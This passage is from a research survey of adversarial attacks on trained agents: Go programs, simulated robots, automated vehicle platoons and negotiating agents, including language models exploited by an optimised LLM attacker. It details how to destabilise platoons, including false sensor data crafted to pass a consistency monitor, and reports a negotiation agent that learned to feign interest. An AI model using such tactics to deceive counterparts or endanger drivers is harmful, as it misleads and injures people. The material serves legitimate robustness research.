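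*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a commentary by a Go player, questions whether KataGo was superhuman if a human can beat it 14 times out of 15. KataGo was superhuman against people who were trying to play good Go, the only opponents against whom anyone had measured it. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against it since 2019, and to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited the flaw. High average performance and long public use are therefore weak evidence about worst-case performance, even in a game where every opponent is trying to win.

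More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not fully protect it. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and found that with 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps as it trained against victims with more search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose the wrong move with a billion.

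Timbers and colleagues, working separately at the same time, reached a similar result on a different program. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers attack won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. They judge AlphaZero at 800 visits to be somewhere between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

### How many inputs the attacker controls

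An image attack can combine tiny changes to thousands of pixels, and several researchers have concluded that classifiers with more inputs are easier to fool. Gleave and colleagues similarly expected an agent to be more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers in the agent's observation. They compared the two versions of sumo, and the adversary won much less often with the ant bodies, where it controls 15 of these numbers, than with the humanoid ones, where it controls 24.

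This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The comparison covers only two kinds of body, and they differ in more than their number of joints. A four-legged body is harder to topple than a two-legged one, so a confused ant may stagger but stay up where a confused humanoid falls. The ant is not entirely immune, either. In a re-implementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the ant adversary seems to stall its victim while barely moving, although this observation comes from watching the matches.

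A much smaller example suggests that an attacker needs to control only a few of the victim's inputs. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) built a simple two-dimensional world in which a robot must carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot observes twelve numbers, which give the exact positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent holds. Only two of them describe the human's position. The human cannot touch the robot and has no bearing on its task.

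Lim and Soh trained five robots for 800,000 steps each alongside a human who moved at random, and then trained three hostile humans against each robot. With the random human, every robot scored close to the maximum of 6. With some of the hostile humans, the average score fell by as much as 126%. The score can fall below zero because the robot loses 0.005 points per step, or 2.5 points over a full 500-step episode. In a typical failure, the human loiters near a corner, and the robot freezes on its way to the second box and stays frozen until time runs out. Some of the hostile humans also lowered the scores of robots they hadn't trained against, in one case by 6.05 points. In at least one case, a human trained against a different robot did more damage than the humans trained against the robot being attacked.

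So attacks of this kind do not require high dimensionality, though it may make them easier to find. No study in this literature seems to have varied the number of inputs while holding the body and the task constant.

### Whether the victims just lacked practice

In the box-carrying game, a human who picks a new direction at every step tends to stay around the same place, so the robot had rarely seen a human standing in a far corner. Perhaps every victim in these experiments failed simply because its training had covered too few situations and the opponent found one that was missing.

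Lim and Soh tested this by training new robots alongside a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered much more of the area. The attacks stopped working, and the new robots' average scores against hostile humans were between 5.27 and 5.60, about the same as with a harmless one. The network still gave weight to the human's position, so the robots had not learned to ignore the human. Lim and Soh suspect that the robots had learned to respond correctly wherever the human stood, but leave this open.

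They do not make clear whether they trained new hostile humans against the new robots, and the strength of this evidence depends on that. If they reused the old hostile humans, the new robots may resist only attacks designed for other robots. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner also looked safe until they trained a new adversary against it.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) provides similar evidence from an attack that changes the situation in which an episode starts rather than the other agent's behaviour. Agents trained with a varied set of partners withstood the attack better than agents trained by plain self-play. The paper attributes the failures to situations the agents had not encountered in training.

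Yet unfamiliarity alone does not explain the results in the robot games. Gleave and colleagues also tested their victims against an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force and collapsed. Neither resembles anything from self-play, and to a human the collapsed one looks rather like the adversary. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo games. They won between 30% and 50% of the time in *Kick and Defend*, so much of the adversary's success in that game might have come from unfamiliarity, or from a kicker that often fails anyway.

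The victims' internal activity supports the same distinction. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victim's network (the outputs of its internal units) while it played different opponents. They fitted a statistical model to the activations produced by a normal opponent and used it to measure how unusual the activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the most improbable activations, but those produced by the random opponent were only slightly more probable, and outside *Kick and Defend* the random opponent hardly ever won. In humanoid sumo, even normal opponents other than the one used to fit the model produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's. Unusual activations are therefore common, and a victim can have them and still win. Over its 20 million training steps, the adversary learned to find the unusual positions that lead to mistakes.

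Defeating a trained agent through behaviour alone seems to require both gaps in the agent's training and an opponent that can search for them. Limited training leaves some situations in which the agent's behaviour was never corrected. The agent acts tolerably in most of these and fails badly in a few. A random opponent seldom reaches those few, but an opponent that learns from its wins and losses can find them. Average test results will therefore understate the risk wherever someone has a reason to search for such failures.

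Broader training can plausibly fill the gaps in the box-carrying game, because the human's position has only two coordinates and a walker can visit most of the area. Go has far too many positions for that. KataGo had played over 50 million training games without learning to judge ring-shaped groups correctly. Its developer later added such positions to its training, but newly trained adversaries still beat it with variants of the attack. The flaw is not specific to KataGo's convolutional network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a quite different architecture, and the same kind of attack beat it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent whose only opponent shares its strength and way of reasoning has little reason to explore positions that both misjudge.

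Thin coverage is a fair description of the cause. But an amateur can learn to defend a ring of stones from a brief explanation, whereas the programs have needed many examples and still fail on versions that a human would find nearly identical. A weakness that training corrects so slowly is a serious defect in a system that has to deal with hostile people.

### Attackers with inside knowledge, and games with allies

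Failing to find an adversary that beats a target is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a better search might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues trained adversaries against 20 targets in simulated football for 50 million steps each, and let some of the adversaries read the target's internal state. Every type of adversary with this access learned faster and ended up stronger than the black-box version. The best ones could read the activations in the last layer of the target's network. A developer who tested these targets only with black-box adversaries would have underestimated their weaknesses even after 50 million steps.

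Casper and colleagues point out that the defender is usually more likely than an attacker to have this knowledge. A company can always inspect its own agent, but an outsider normally cannot unless the company publishes the weights. White-box adversaries are therefore more useful for testing an agent before release than for modelling a likely attacker.

Other work has made the attack stronger or extended it to new kinds of game. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, dropped the zero-sum assumption and reported adversaries that exploited their victims significantly better than the earlier method did. The original method isn't useful when both players earn the same reward, because an adversary that wants its partner to score badly can simply refuse to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025)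 shows this in a coin-collecting game, where the adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting nothing and so revealed no fault in any of them.

The paper's own method rules out such self-sabotage and searches for partners that play sensibly but expose a weakness. In one cooperative game, a policy that earned 240 points with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with a partner found in this way. The policy had learned to expect that two agents who meet always pass each other clockwise, and it could not cope with a partner who went the other way. This failure is less clearly a fault in the victim than the runner's fall was, because each agent's habit works with a partner who shares it.

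Attacks from inside a team are similarly hard to interpret. Some researchers let the attacker take over one member of a cooperating team and measure how often the team fails. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that a team may fail just because it has lost a useful member. In its experiments, making one team member act at random severely raised the failure rate. The damage from an attack can therefore be credited to the adversary's skill only if it clearly exceeds the damage from a random teammate, just as the fallen blocker had to do better than a lifeless body.

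## Vehicle platoons: attacks through braking and acceleration

The weaknesses of the simulated runner and of KataGo lay somewhere in their network weights, and researchers had to train an opponent to find them. A car on cruise control, by contrast, follows a formula short enough to analyse by hand. An engineer or attacker who knows the formula can calculate which movements of the car ahead will disturb the follower most.

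### Which vehicles a car reacts to

A car on ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) relies on its own sensors, while cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages from other vehicles. *Attacker-Induced Traffic Flow Instability in a Stream of Automated Vehicles* (Dunn, 2015) surveys designs of both kinds. In some cooperative designs the leader broadcasts its intended speed, and in others each vehicle sends its speed and acceleration to the one behind. A car that learns by radio that the car ahead is braking can slow down before its radar shows a closing gap, so it can follow more closely. The designers of one system in the survey claim stability at a time gap of 0.1 seconds, which is just over 3 metres at 70 mph.

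Most of these designs use one-way control, in which each vehicle reacts only to vehicles ahead. A hostile car can then disturb the traffic behind it but has no effect on the cars in front. Under two-way control, each vehicle also watches the one behind. The law that Dadras analysed gives every car between the first and the last the acceleration

a = k_p × (gap ahead − gap behind) + k_d × (speed ahead + speed behind − 2 × own speed).

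The cars move as though springs and shock absorbers joined each one to its neighbours, where k_p is the stiffness of the springs and k_d is the strength of the shock absorbers. This coupling lets the cars hold a fixed distance at any speed without a radio, and it also lets a car at the back of the platoon influence those ahead of it.

### How a small oscillation grows along a line

Consider one-way control without radio. Each car follows the law that Gunter and colleagues fitted to their test cars, without the standstill distance and the sensor delay:

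a = k₁ × (gap − h × v) + k₂ × (u − v),

where u and v are again the speeds of the car ahead and of the car itself, and h is the time gap.

Suppose all the cars are cruising steadily and the front car's speed starts to vary. Let U and V be the changes in the two cars' speeds. The gap grows at the rate U − V. Engineers solve such problems with the Laplace transform, which replaces "the rate of change of" with multiplication by a variable s, and adding up over time with division by s. The law becomes

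sV = k₁ × ((U − V)/s − hV) + k₂ × (U − V).

Multiplying by s and collecting terms gives the ratio of the follower's variation to the front car's:

H(s) = V/U = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₂ + k₁h)s + k₁).

For a steady oscillation of ω radians per second, s equals jω, where j is the square root of −1. The size of H then shows how much larger or smaller the follower's swings are than the front car's:

|H|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁h)²ω²).

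The follower damps the oscillation if the denominator is larger than the numerator. After cancelling, this happens when

ω² > k₁ × (2 − 2k₂h − k₁h²).

If the right-hand side is positive, the follower magnifies every oscillation slower than a certain rhythm. To rule out magnification at every rhythm, the controller must satisfy

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

This is the condition for string stability, and Dunn uses an equivalent one. A car with fixed spacing tries to keep the same distance at every speed, so h = 0 and the left-hand side is zero whatever the gains. Such a car therefore needs two-way control or information by radio to avoid magnifying disturbances.

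For a car with h = 1 second, k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 1.2, so a line of these cars is not string stable. The table shows what happens when the front car's speed swings by 1 m/s above and below its average.

| Time for one full oscillation | Size of each car's swing relative to the car ahead | Swing of the 20th follower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.77 | 0.006 m/s |
| 15.7 s | 1.00 | 1 m/s |
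| 24 s | 1.06 | 3.2 m/s |
| 60 s | 1.02 | 1.5 m/s |

Even at the worst rhythm, each car increases the swing in speed by only 6%, which a test with two cars could easily miss. Over 20 cars, the swing more than triples. The front driver can cause this with gentle acceleration and braking, since a swing of 1 m/s over 24 seconds never requires more than about 0.26 m/s² of either. Quick jabs at the brake look more aggressive but die out after a few cars.

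The manufacturer could make this line string stable by raising k₂ to 0.9, which would make each car react more sharply to differences in speed. It could also lengthen the time gap to about 1.5 seconds. At 30 m/s, that would increase the distance between cars from 30 metres to 46, so the road would carry fewer cars.

Real cars can do worse than this example. In the test by Gunter and colleagues, the slow-down grew by an average of about 23% from one car to the next. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because the test used a single slow-down and the example uses a steady oscillation. A follower's controller responds in the same way to an innocent slow-down and a malicious one, so the experiment also serves as a field test of a crude attack in which the attacker brakes once. It did not test repeated slow-downs, whose rhythm an attacker could tune to the cars behind.

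This is the purest form of the attack, because the driver needs only an ordinary car. It depends on a long line of automated cars in one lane, with few human drivers among them and no lane changes. The formula leaves out the limits of brakes and engines, so the growth it predicts must stop at some point, often when a car comes to a standstill.

### Attacks from inside a two-way platoon

Under two-way control, each car corrects for errors both ahead and behind, which should make the platoon steadier. Dadras shows that this also lets a single member set the spacing of all the cars ahead of it, because every car in the middle settles where the gap ahead equals the gap behind. Suppose ten vehicles travel 10 metres apart behind a leader that holds a constant speed, and the last vehicle closes its gap to 5 metres and keeps it there. The car in front of it moves forward to even out its two gaps,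 which shortens the gap to the next car, and the adjustment continues up the line until every gap is 5 metres.

In a two-way platoon, each car responds to the car behind it as well as the car ahead. A hostile member can therefore make the cars ahead of it collide by aiming for a spacing of zero or less. It can also make them brake and accelerate endlessly without crashing by gently varying the spacing it aims for. The attack looks like simple tailgating, which a one-way controller would ignore because it responds only to the car ahead.

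In *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment*, Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma (2015) studied a more violent attack, which Dadras's dissertation describes in detail. One follower changes the gain on relative speed in its own controller and then accelerates and brakes in rhythm. In a normal car, this gain damps oscillations by removing energy from them. If the attacker makes the gain sufficiently negative, its car adds energy instead, as someone pushing a child on a swing does. The oscillation grows with each cycle until the cars collide or reach the limits of their engines and brakes.

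The attack can break either string stability, which means that errors do not grow along the line of vehicles, or plain stability, which means that disturbances die out over time. When all the cars are identical and none is controlled by an attacker, string stability implies stability. With an attacker in the platoon, neither property implies the other. Dadras describes a 20-vehicle platoon that settles down over time even though errors grow along the line, and a three-vehicle platoon in which errors shrink along the line but grow over time. A designer who checks only one property can therefore miss an attack on the other.

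An attacker can cause a crash more simply by ignoring the controller and driving into the platoon, but oscillation makes the crash worse. In a simulation with the attacker at the back, the growing oscillations brought the other cars to high speed just before they ran into the leader. The average relative speed at impact could be 60% higher than if the attacker had only accelerated, and the kinetic energy 160% higher. Two attackers near opposite ends of a ten-vehicle platoon could make it collapse onto a car in the middle by oscillating in opposite directions. Limiting every vehicle's speed and acceleration weakened that attack but did not prevent it, and the relative speed at impact was still 35% higher than in a collision without oscillation.

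Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma claim to prove that the attack works from any position, but the version of the proof in the dissertation has a gap. It relies on a test for instability that is valid only for symmetric matrices (tables of numbers that read the same across as down), and the matrix describing the platoon is not symmetric. The same test would classify a stable platoon as unstable. The dissertation's numerical calculations are stronger evidence for the claim, and they show a workable attack at every follower's position in platoons of three to ten vehicles.

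### Why the attacker's position matters

Besides causing an oscillation, an attacker might try to bring every other car to a particular gap and speed by choosing its own movements. Engineers call a system controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Dadras tested controllability for a platoon of five vehicles, whose state consists of four gaps and four relative speeds.

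If the leader ignores its followers, an attacker in the last or middle position can in principle control all eight of these quantities, while an attacker second from the back can control only six independent combinations of them. If the leader also reacts to the car behind it, the middle becomes the weakest position for an attacker, with control over only four independent combinations. This is because the two cars ahead of the attacker and the two behind then respond symmetrically, so the attacker cannot move one pair without moving the other in the same way.

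However, controllability is a weak guide to danger because it sets no limit on how hard the attacker may brake or accelerate. An arrangement counts as attainable even if reaching it takes more force than any car can produce. Dadras acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a general controller for such an attack. A later chapter of the dissertation therefore calculates which gaps and speeds the attacker can reach with limited effort and time.

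The calculation covers five vehicles spaced 4 metres apart and a ten-second attack. The attacker may add up to 5 m/s² of acceleration or braking to its normal controller's commands. From any follower's position, it can make cars ahead of it collide, but not cars behind it, and the colliding cars differ in speed by only about 0.2 m/s, which would cause almost no damage. If the attacker also changes its control gains while keeping the platoon stable, the speed difference rises to about 3 m/s with the attacker at the back and 5 m/s with the attacker directly behind the leader. With gains that make the platoon unstable, the set of states the platoon can reach keeps growing for as long as the attack lasts.

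The two calculations differ in how freely the attacker can move, so they do not show that motion alone is almost harmless or that the danger comes from reprogramming the controller. The other cars in this platoon sense only the attacker's position and speed, so they respond to a given movement in the same way whether a driver or altered software produced it. In the milder case, the attacker's own controller keeps running and counteracts the attack by acting to restore the proper spacing. A hostile driver would switch that controller off. The limit of 5 metres per second squared also applies only to the acceleration the attacker adds, not to the total acceleration of its car.

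A driver with full control of the pedals can therefore probably do more damage than the 0.2 m/s figure indicates. The figure is also low because the method deliberately calculates a set smaller than the true one. Altered software has a practical advantage in timing, since a program can measure the next car's movement and brake or accelerate at the right moment in every cycle, which a person would find difficult to keep up. But an attacker could also have their own program work the pedals, and the surrounding cars would still receive only accurate readings of the car's movement.

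### How many hostile cars a long line can absorb

Dunn studied a crowded road where the victims are string stable. One attacker achieves little there, because each victim shrinks the disturbance before passing it on. In a simulation of 20 vehicles, the swings faded towards the back of the line. Several attackers can overcome this if each one magnifies the disturbance again before it dies away.

Suppose that, at the chosen rhythm, an attacking car multiplies the swings by G_a, which is more than 1, and a victim multiplies them by G_v, which is less than 1. With n victims behind each attacker, the disturbance grows along the line if

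G_a × G_vⁿ > 1, or n < ln G_a / ln(1/G_v).

In Dunn's example, the attacker magnifies the swings by a factor of 16.76, and each victim reduces them to about 80.5% of their size. The formula gives n < 13, or one attacker for every 13 victims, which Dunn states as a density of 7.7%. In simulations of 100 vehicles, the disturbance faded along the line when 6% of the cars were hostile and grew when 8% were.

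That threshold depends on how strongly the attackers magnify the disturbance and how well the victims damp it. In later simulations, Dunn used attackers that magnify it 42.7 times, and by the same formula slightly under 6% of the vehicles would need to be attackers. The calculation assumes that the attackers are evenly spaced along the line.

In most of Dunn's attacks, one driver at the front starts the disturbance and the other hostile cars magnify it through changed control gains. The owners of those other cars may be accomplices, or may not know that somebody has altered their software. Recruiting eight accomplices and placing them among a hundred cars would be hard. Hijacking cars requires breaking into their software, but a flaw in one popular model could let an attacker hijack enough of them at once.

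### Five automated control laws and a model of a human driver

Dunn tested five control laws from the engineering literature against this attack. In each simulation, 100 cars travelled at 70 mph in a single lane for 20 minutes, and about 8% of them were hostile. The attackers all used the same time-gap law, similar to the one analysed above. For comparison, Dunn also let the victims follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula other researchers developed to imitate human driving.

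| Victims' control law | Distance from car to car at the start | Typical variation in victims' speed | Vehicles at least 10% off the intended speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time gap, no radio | 31 m | 1.1 m/s | 8% |
| Time gap that varies with relative speed, no radio | 17 m | 3.4 m/s | 27% |
| Fixed distance, leader's speed by radio | 15 m | 5.9 m/s | 44% |
| Constant time gap, data from the car ahead by radio | 25 m | 9.8 m/s | 46% |
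| Time gap with estimated acceleration, no radio | 23 m | 11.7 m/s | 62% |
| Human-driver model, 1.6 s time gap | 65 m | 0.09 m/s | 0% |
| Human-driver model, 0.8 s time gap | 36 m | 0.19 m/s | 0% |

The variation is a standard deviation, measured after the first 400 seconds. The thesis elsewhere gives about 3 m/s for the law in the top row, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A larger problem with the rows below it is that Dunn's simulation lets cars pass through one another, and some had already collided near the start of the attack. On a road, the traffic would have stopped at that point. The numbers therefore measure how strong the disturbance was, but not how such traffic would behave for 20 minutes.

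The disturbance passed through the platoon under all five automated control laws, even though each law is guaranteed to be string stable. That guarantee holds only if every car in the line follows the law, so a few cars that magnify errors are enough to void it. Radio gave no obvious protection, since the two laws that use it did worse than the simplest law without it. However, those two laws also kept the cars closer together, and the simulations do not separate the effect of radio from the effect of spacing.

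Dunn concludes that the attack would not work on human drivers. The human-driver model resists it well, even at the shorter time gap, where its spacing is close to that of the simplest automated law. The model's target distance increases with the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, so the simulated car drops back from one that behaves erratically. But the simulated driver reacts without delay and never looks away. Dunn also notes that the same model predicts stop-and-go waves in dense traffic with no attacker at all. The result is therefore better evidence that this following rule resists the attack than that human drivers do. An automated car could use the same rule, but it would take up more road space.

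A harsher version of the attack used gains that were unstable from the start, so the front car had to brake only once, for ten seconds. Against the simplest automated law, the cars at the back eventually swung between a standstill and the simulation's top speed of 100 mph. Against the human-driver model, the attack had much effect only on the first few cars behind each attacker. Victims' speeds varied by about 3 m/s, and on average 22% of the victims were at least 10% off the intended speed.

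Dunn also built small electric vehicles, about a tenth the size of a car, and ran them along a cable that kept them straight. In the test with an attacker, six vehicles drove in a line, and the one directly behind the leader used gains that magnify disturbances. The disturbance died out by the second vehicle behind the attacker. This agrees with the theory's prediction that a lone attacker cannot defeat a string-stable line. The test did not cover the more alarming prediction, which needs several attackers and a much longer line. Dunn suggested simulating a long line in pieces, by recording the last vehicle's motion and replaying it as the leader's motion in the next run, but the thesis reports no results from this method.

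### Wasting fuel and breaking up the platoon

An attacker can make nearby vehicles use more energy without causing a crash or an ever-growing oscillation. Dunn describes an earlier attack by Gerdes, Winstead and Heaslip (2013), in which a hostile vehicle brakes and accelerates in optimised sequences to do this. A 2013 master's thesis by Sosa, also at Utah State University, analyses a similar attack on platoons and how different control strategies and drive trains affect it. The platoon stays stable throughout, so a check for instability would not detect the attack.

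A rough calculation shows how much extra energy a mild oscillation in speed can use. At a steady 30 m/s, a 1,500 kg car facing a constant resistance of 500 newtons from the air and tyres needs 150 kilojoules from its engine to travel 300 metres. If its speed instead rises from 28 to 32 m/s in five seconds and falls back in the next five, the engine has to supply 255 kilojoules while the car speeds up. Resistance alone is then too weak to slow the car in time, so the brakes turn 105 kilojoules into heat. The car covers the same distance in the same ten seconds but uses 70% more energy. An electric car that recovers energy when it brakes would lose less.

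Saving fuel is one of the main reasons for forming platoons, so an attack of this size could remove that benefit without anyone noticing a hazard. The attacker wastes fuel too, because its own car has to speed up and slow down. But if the victims magnify the oscillation, each can waste more than the attacker, and one attacker may have many cars behind it.

The attacker can also mount a disbanding attack, making the ride so uncomfortable or frightening that drivers switch off the automation and the platoon breaks up. Dunn observes that, short of a collision, victims of the harsher attack could recover only by switching off the automation or leaving the road, and that they would be safer driving by hand. Drivers have more reason to take over when they are good at coping with erratic traffic, but doing so gives a disbanding attacker what it wants.

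The switch to human driving can be dangerous. Under the fixed-distance law in Dunn's simulations, the cars start 15 metres apart, which a car at 70 mph covers in less than half a second. A driver who takes over at that distance has almost no time to react to the car ahead. Once drivers open safer gaps, the road holds fewer vehicles. In the simulations, it held 62 vehicles per kilometre under the fixed-distance law and 16 under the human-driver model at the longer time gap.

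Sometimes the automation switches off before the driver intervenes, as it did in the last car in the test by Gunter and colleagues. A disbanding attack on such cars would need no special software or knowledge of the controller. If the automation stays on through the disturbance, whether the attack would work depends on how much discomfort drivers will accept, which control theory cannot predict.

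### What false data can do that motion cannot

All these attackers have to move a real car, whereas an attacker who injects false data into a sensor reading or a radio channel can make the victim follow a car that does not exist.

The difference is easiest to see with the one-way law. At a steady speed, the follower settles at a gap of h × v, which is 30 metres when h = 1 second and v = 30 m/s. The front driver can shorten the gap for a while by braking, but once the speed is steady again, the follower returns to a gap of h × v. Suppose instead that an attacker adds 20 metres to the follower's reading of the gap. The follower then settles where the reading is 30 metres, which is only 10 metres behind the front car. It stays there for as long as the false reading lasts, even though both cars are being driven normally.

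A sudden jump of 20 metres might alert a monitor that checks the readings against the laws of motion. A patient attacker can avoid the jump by adding 0.1 m/s to the reported speed of the front car and lengthening the reported gap at the same rate. The readings then describe an imaginary car that is pulling away very slowly, and they stay consistent with each other throughout. After 200 seconds the imaginary car is 20 metres ahead of the real one. The attacker can then hold that difference constant, or keep increasing it until the follower hits a car that is 30 metres away according to its readings. The attacker can also hide the real car's braking entirely, whereas a hostile driver's braking is always visible to the follower.

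Falsifying the data a car receives requires access to its sensors or radio link. To change radar readings, the attacker has to get into the victim's car or deceive the sensor with external equipment. If the controller relies on radio messages, the attacker can tamper with the link. Dadras considers false data in messages more harmful than jamming because it is harder to identify. A follower's radar can expose a false message about the car directly ahead, but not one about a leader several cars away.

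A legitimate member of a cooperative platoon can send false radio messages without breaking into any system. DeBruhl and colleagues, whose work Dadras summarises, designed insider attacks that exploit the platoon's controller. They propose that each car compare the messages it receives with the behaviour it expects and, when the two disagree, fall back on ordinary ACC, using radar alone. The car then ignores the false messages, but it is as exposed to hostile driving as any other car on ACC. It may be more exposed if it keeps the short gap that the radio made possible. At a time gap of 0.3 seconds, a radar-only follower with k₁ = 0.2 satisfies the condition for string stability only if k₂ is at least 3.3, compared with 0.9 at a gap of one second. Reacting that strongly to every difference in speed would make the ride rough, so the car also has to widen its gap when it stops using the radio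 messages.

*Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, considers a more ambitious attacker, who aims to guide a platoon along a chosen path without being detected. It examines how the resources this requires depend on the platoon's control law and on which vehicles exchange information. A hostile driver needs no access to the communication links between vehicles, but can influence the platoon only by moving a car that neighbouring vehicles can sense.

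## Automated negotiation: attacks through offers and messages

An attacker in an automated negotiation acts only by sending offers and messages. It can demand 1,000 in one message and 60 in the next, and it can claim to be anyone. A hostile driver, by contrast, has to move a heavy car, and the cars behind can measure how it moves. The negotiating attacker is limited mostly by the protocol, the rules that set who may act when, which actions exist and what each action commits a party to.

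### What the other side controls

In most of the systems described here, two parties take turns. On its turn, a party can send a message, take a formal action such as making or accepting an offer, or do both. The counterpart decides what it offers, what it says and how long it holds out. It can also walk away, which usually leaves both sides with nothing.

The attacker cannot change the instructions that the victim's owner wrote, the victim's price limit or the protocol. It may discover the limit by asking or by watching how the victim's offers change. It may also send text that leads the victim to disregard its instructions, which still counts as behaviour. But no deal exists until the victim agrees to one. A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal after subtracting its own cost, and a victim that can refuse without loss can always secure a surplus of zero by refusing. If it agrees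 to less, it has made a mistake, however dishonest the other side was. A small positive surplus may mean only that the other side was stubborn.

### How a patient seller exploits a predictable buyer

Take again the buyer who values a machine at 100 and the seller who would accept 60. Suppose the buyer's program raises its offer according to the clock alone:

offer in round t = 60 + 40 × (t/10)ᶜ, for t = 1 to 10.

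The program starts near 60, reaches its limit of 100 in the tenth round and then leaves. The exponent c determines whether it concedes early or late.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes early (c = ½) | 72.6 | 88.3 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Concedes steadily (c = 1) | 64 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| Concedes late (c = 4) | 60.0 | 62.5 | 86.2 | 100 |

A seller who knows the rule refuses every offer until round 10 and takes the whole gain of 40. The late-conceding program concedes little for most of the negotiation but ends at the same price. Because the offers depend only on time, refusing one does not make later ones worse. Even if delay costs the seller something, such as storage fees, holding out to the end is still the best response to both the steady and the late-conceding program as long as that cost is below 4 per round.

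The seller first has to learn the rule. Two offers from the steady program are enough to see that it adds 4 each time, but not where it will stop, and a seller who waits one round too long loses the deal. The seller could learn the stopping point from a few earlier sales to the same program or by practising against a copy of it.

The buyer could match each of the seller's concessions by the same amount. The seller then gains nothing by stonewalling, but can still raise the final price by opening higher, because the two sides meet halfway between their opening prices. If the buyer opens at 60, a seller who opens at 100 gets 80, while one who opens at 130 gets 95. Refusing to pay more than, say, 85 would limit the damage from both tactics, but the buyer would lose every deal with a seller whose own cost lies between 85 and 100.

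Language models can concede even faster than these rules. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an untrained model with a budget of $56 for an item listed at $70. It opened at $50 and, when the seller asked for $60, immediately offered its full $56, so a seller would not need to hold out to get the buyer's highest price.

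### Negotiators trained on books, hats and balls

Learned negotiators had weaknesses of this kind well before today's language models. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 text negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained one neural network to imitate the people, but it compromised too readily. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to raise its own score in negotiations with the first. They kept the first network fixed during this training because, when both networks learned, their language drifted away from human language.

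Lewis and colleagues trained an agent against a frozen partner to make it a better negotiator, but adversarial policies are trained the same way, and the results look similar. Their strongest version, which also simulated how the conversation might continue before sending each message, beat the imitation agent by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94% of the time. Against people it scored 4.6 to their 4.2, and only 57% of those negotiations ended in a deal. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitation agent gave in, but people often preferred to take nothing.

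The agents also learned to feign interest in items they did not want. In one published dialogue, the program valued two hats at 5 points each and the four books and the ball at nothing. It opened by asking for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books, asked for the hats and got them, for a perfect score of 10 against the partner's 6. Nobody had programmed the tactic, and dishonesty was rare in the human dialogues. The agents learned it because giving up items they did not value still helped to close a deal.

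In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) trained an attacker to play this game. It acted only through dialogue, and its reward was its own score minus the victim's. It beat the imitation agent by 4.25 points on average, whereas an ordinary trained negotiator beat that agent by 2.68. It also beat the trained negotiator by 2.32, although two such negotiators had scored almost equally when they played each other. In one dialogue the attacker wrote "take book you get rest", and the victim answered "deal" and then recorded only the book for itself. The attacker scored 9 and the victim 2.

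Some of that lead may come from an advantage that ordinary participants lack. In the original game, each side separately records what it believes they agreed, and both score zero if the records conflict. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the attacker whatever the victim had not claimed, so every negotiation counted as agreed and the attacker could send confusing messages without risking the deal. Under the original rule, 24% of negotiations between two trained negotiators ended without agreement.

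The attacks also depended on the item values and the earlier conversation, so an attacker who reused lines from successful attacks in other negotiations finished 1.19 points behind the trained negotiator. An attacker who could read the victim's weights led by as much as 5.78 points. Training the victim against the dialogue-only attacker turned that attacker's lead of 2.32 points into a deficit of 1.80, but an attacker using the strongest weight-based attack still led by 3.98.

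### An opponent that searches for profit

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to general-purpose language models. The attacker was also a language model, GPT-5.2, and the search changed its instructions but not its weights. The search started from plain instructions to maximise payoff, wrote variants, played each one against the victim, kept those that earned the most and varied them again. It needed only a few dozen variants. Nobody told the attacker which tactics to use, and no judge read the transcripts during the search.

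In the main game, a version of ultimatum bargaining, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100. Each has a private cost of 30, so a player's surplus is its share minus 30, and any deal gives the two a combined surplus of 40. Without a deal, both get zero. Before the search, the attacker's average surplus was between 20 and 22 against every victim, close to an equal split. The table shows the results after the search, over 20 games per victim.

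| Victim | Attacker's surplus before search | Attacker's surplus after search | Victim's surplus after search | Victim's surplus with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

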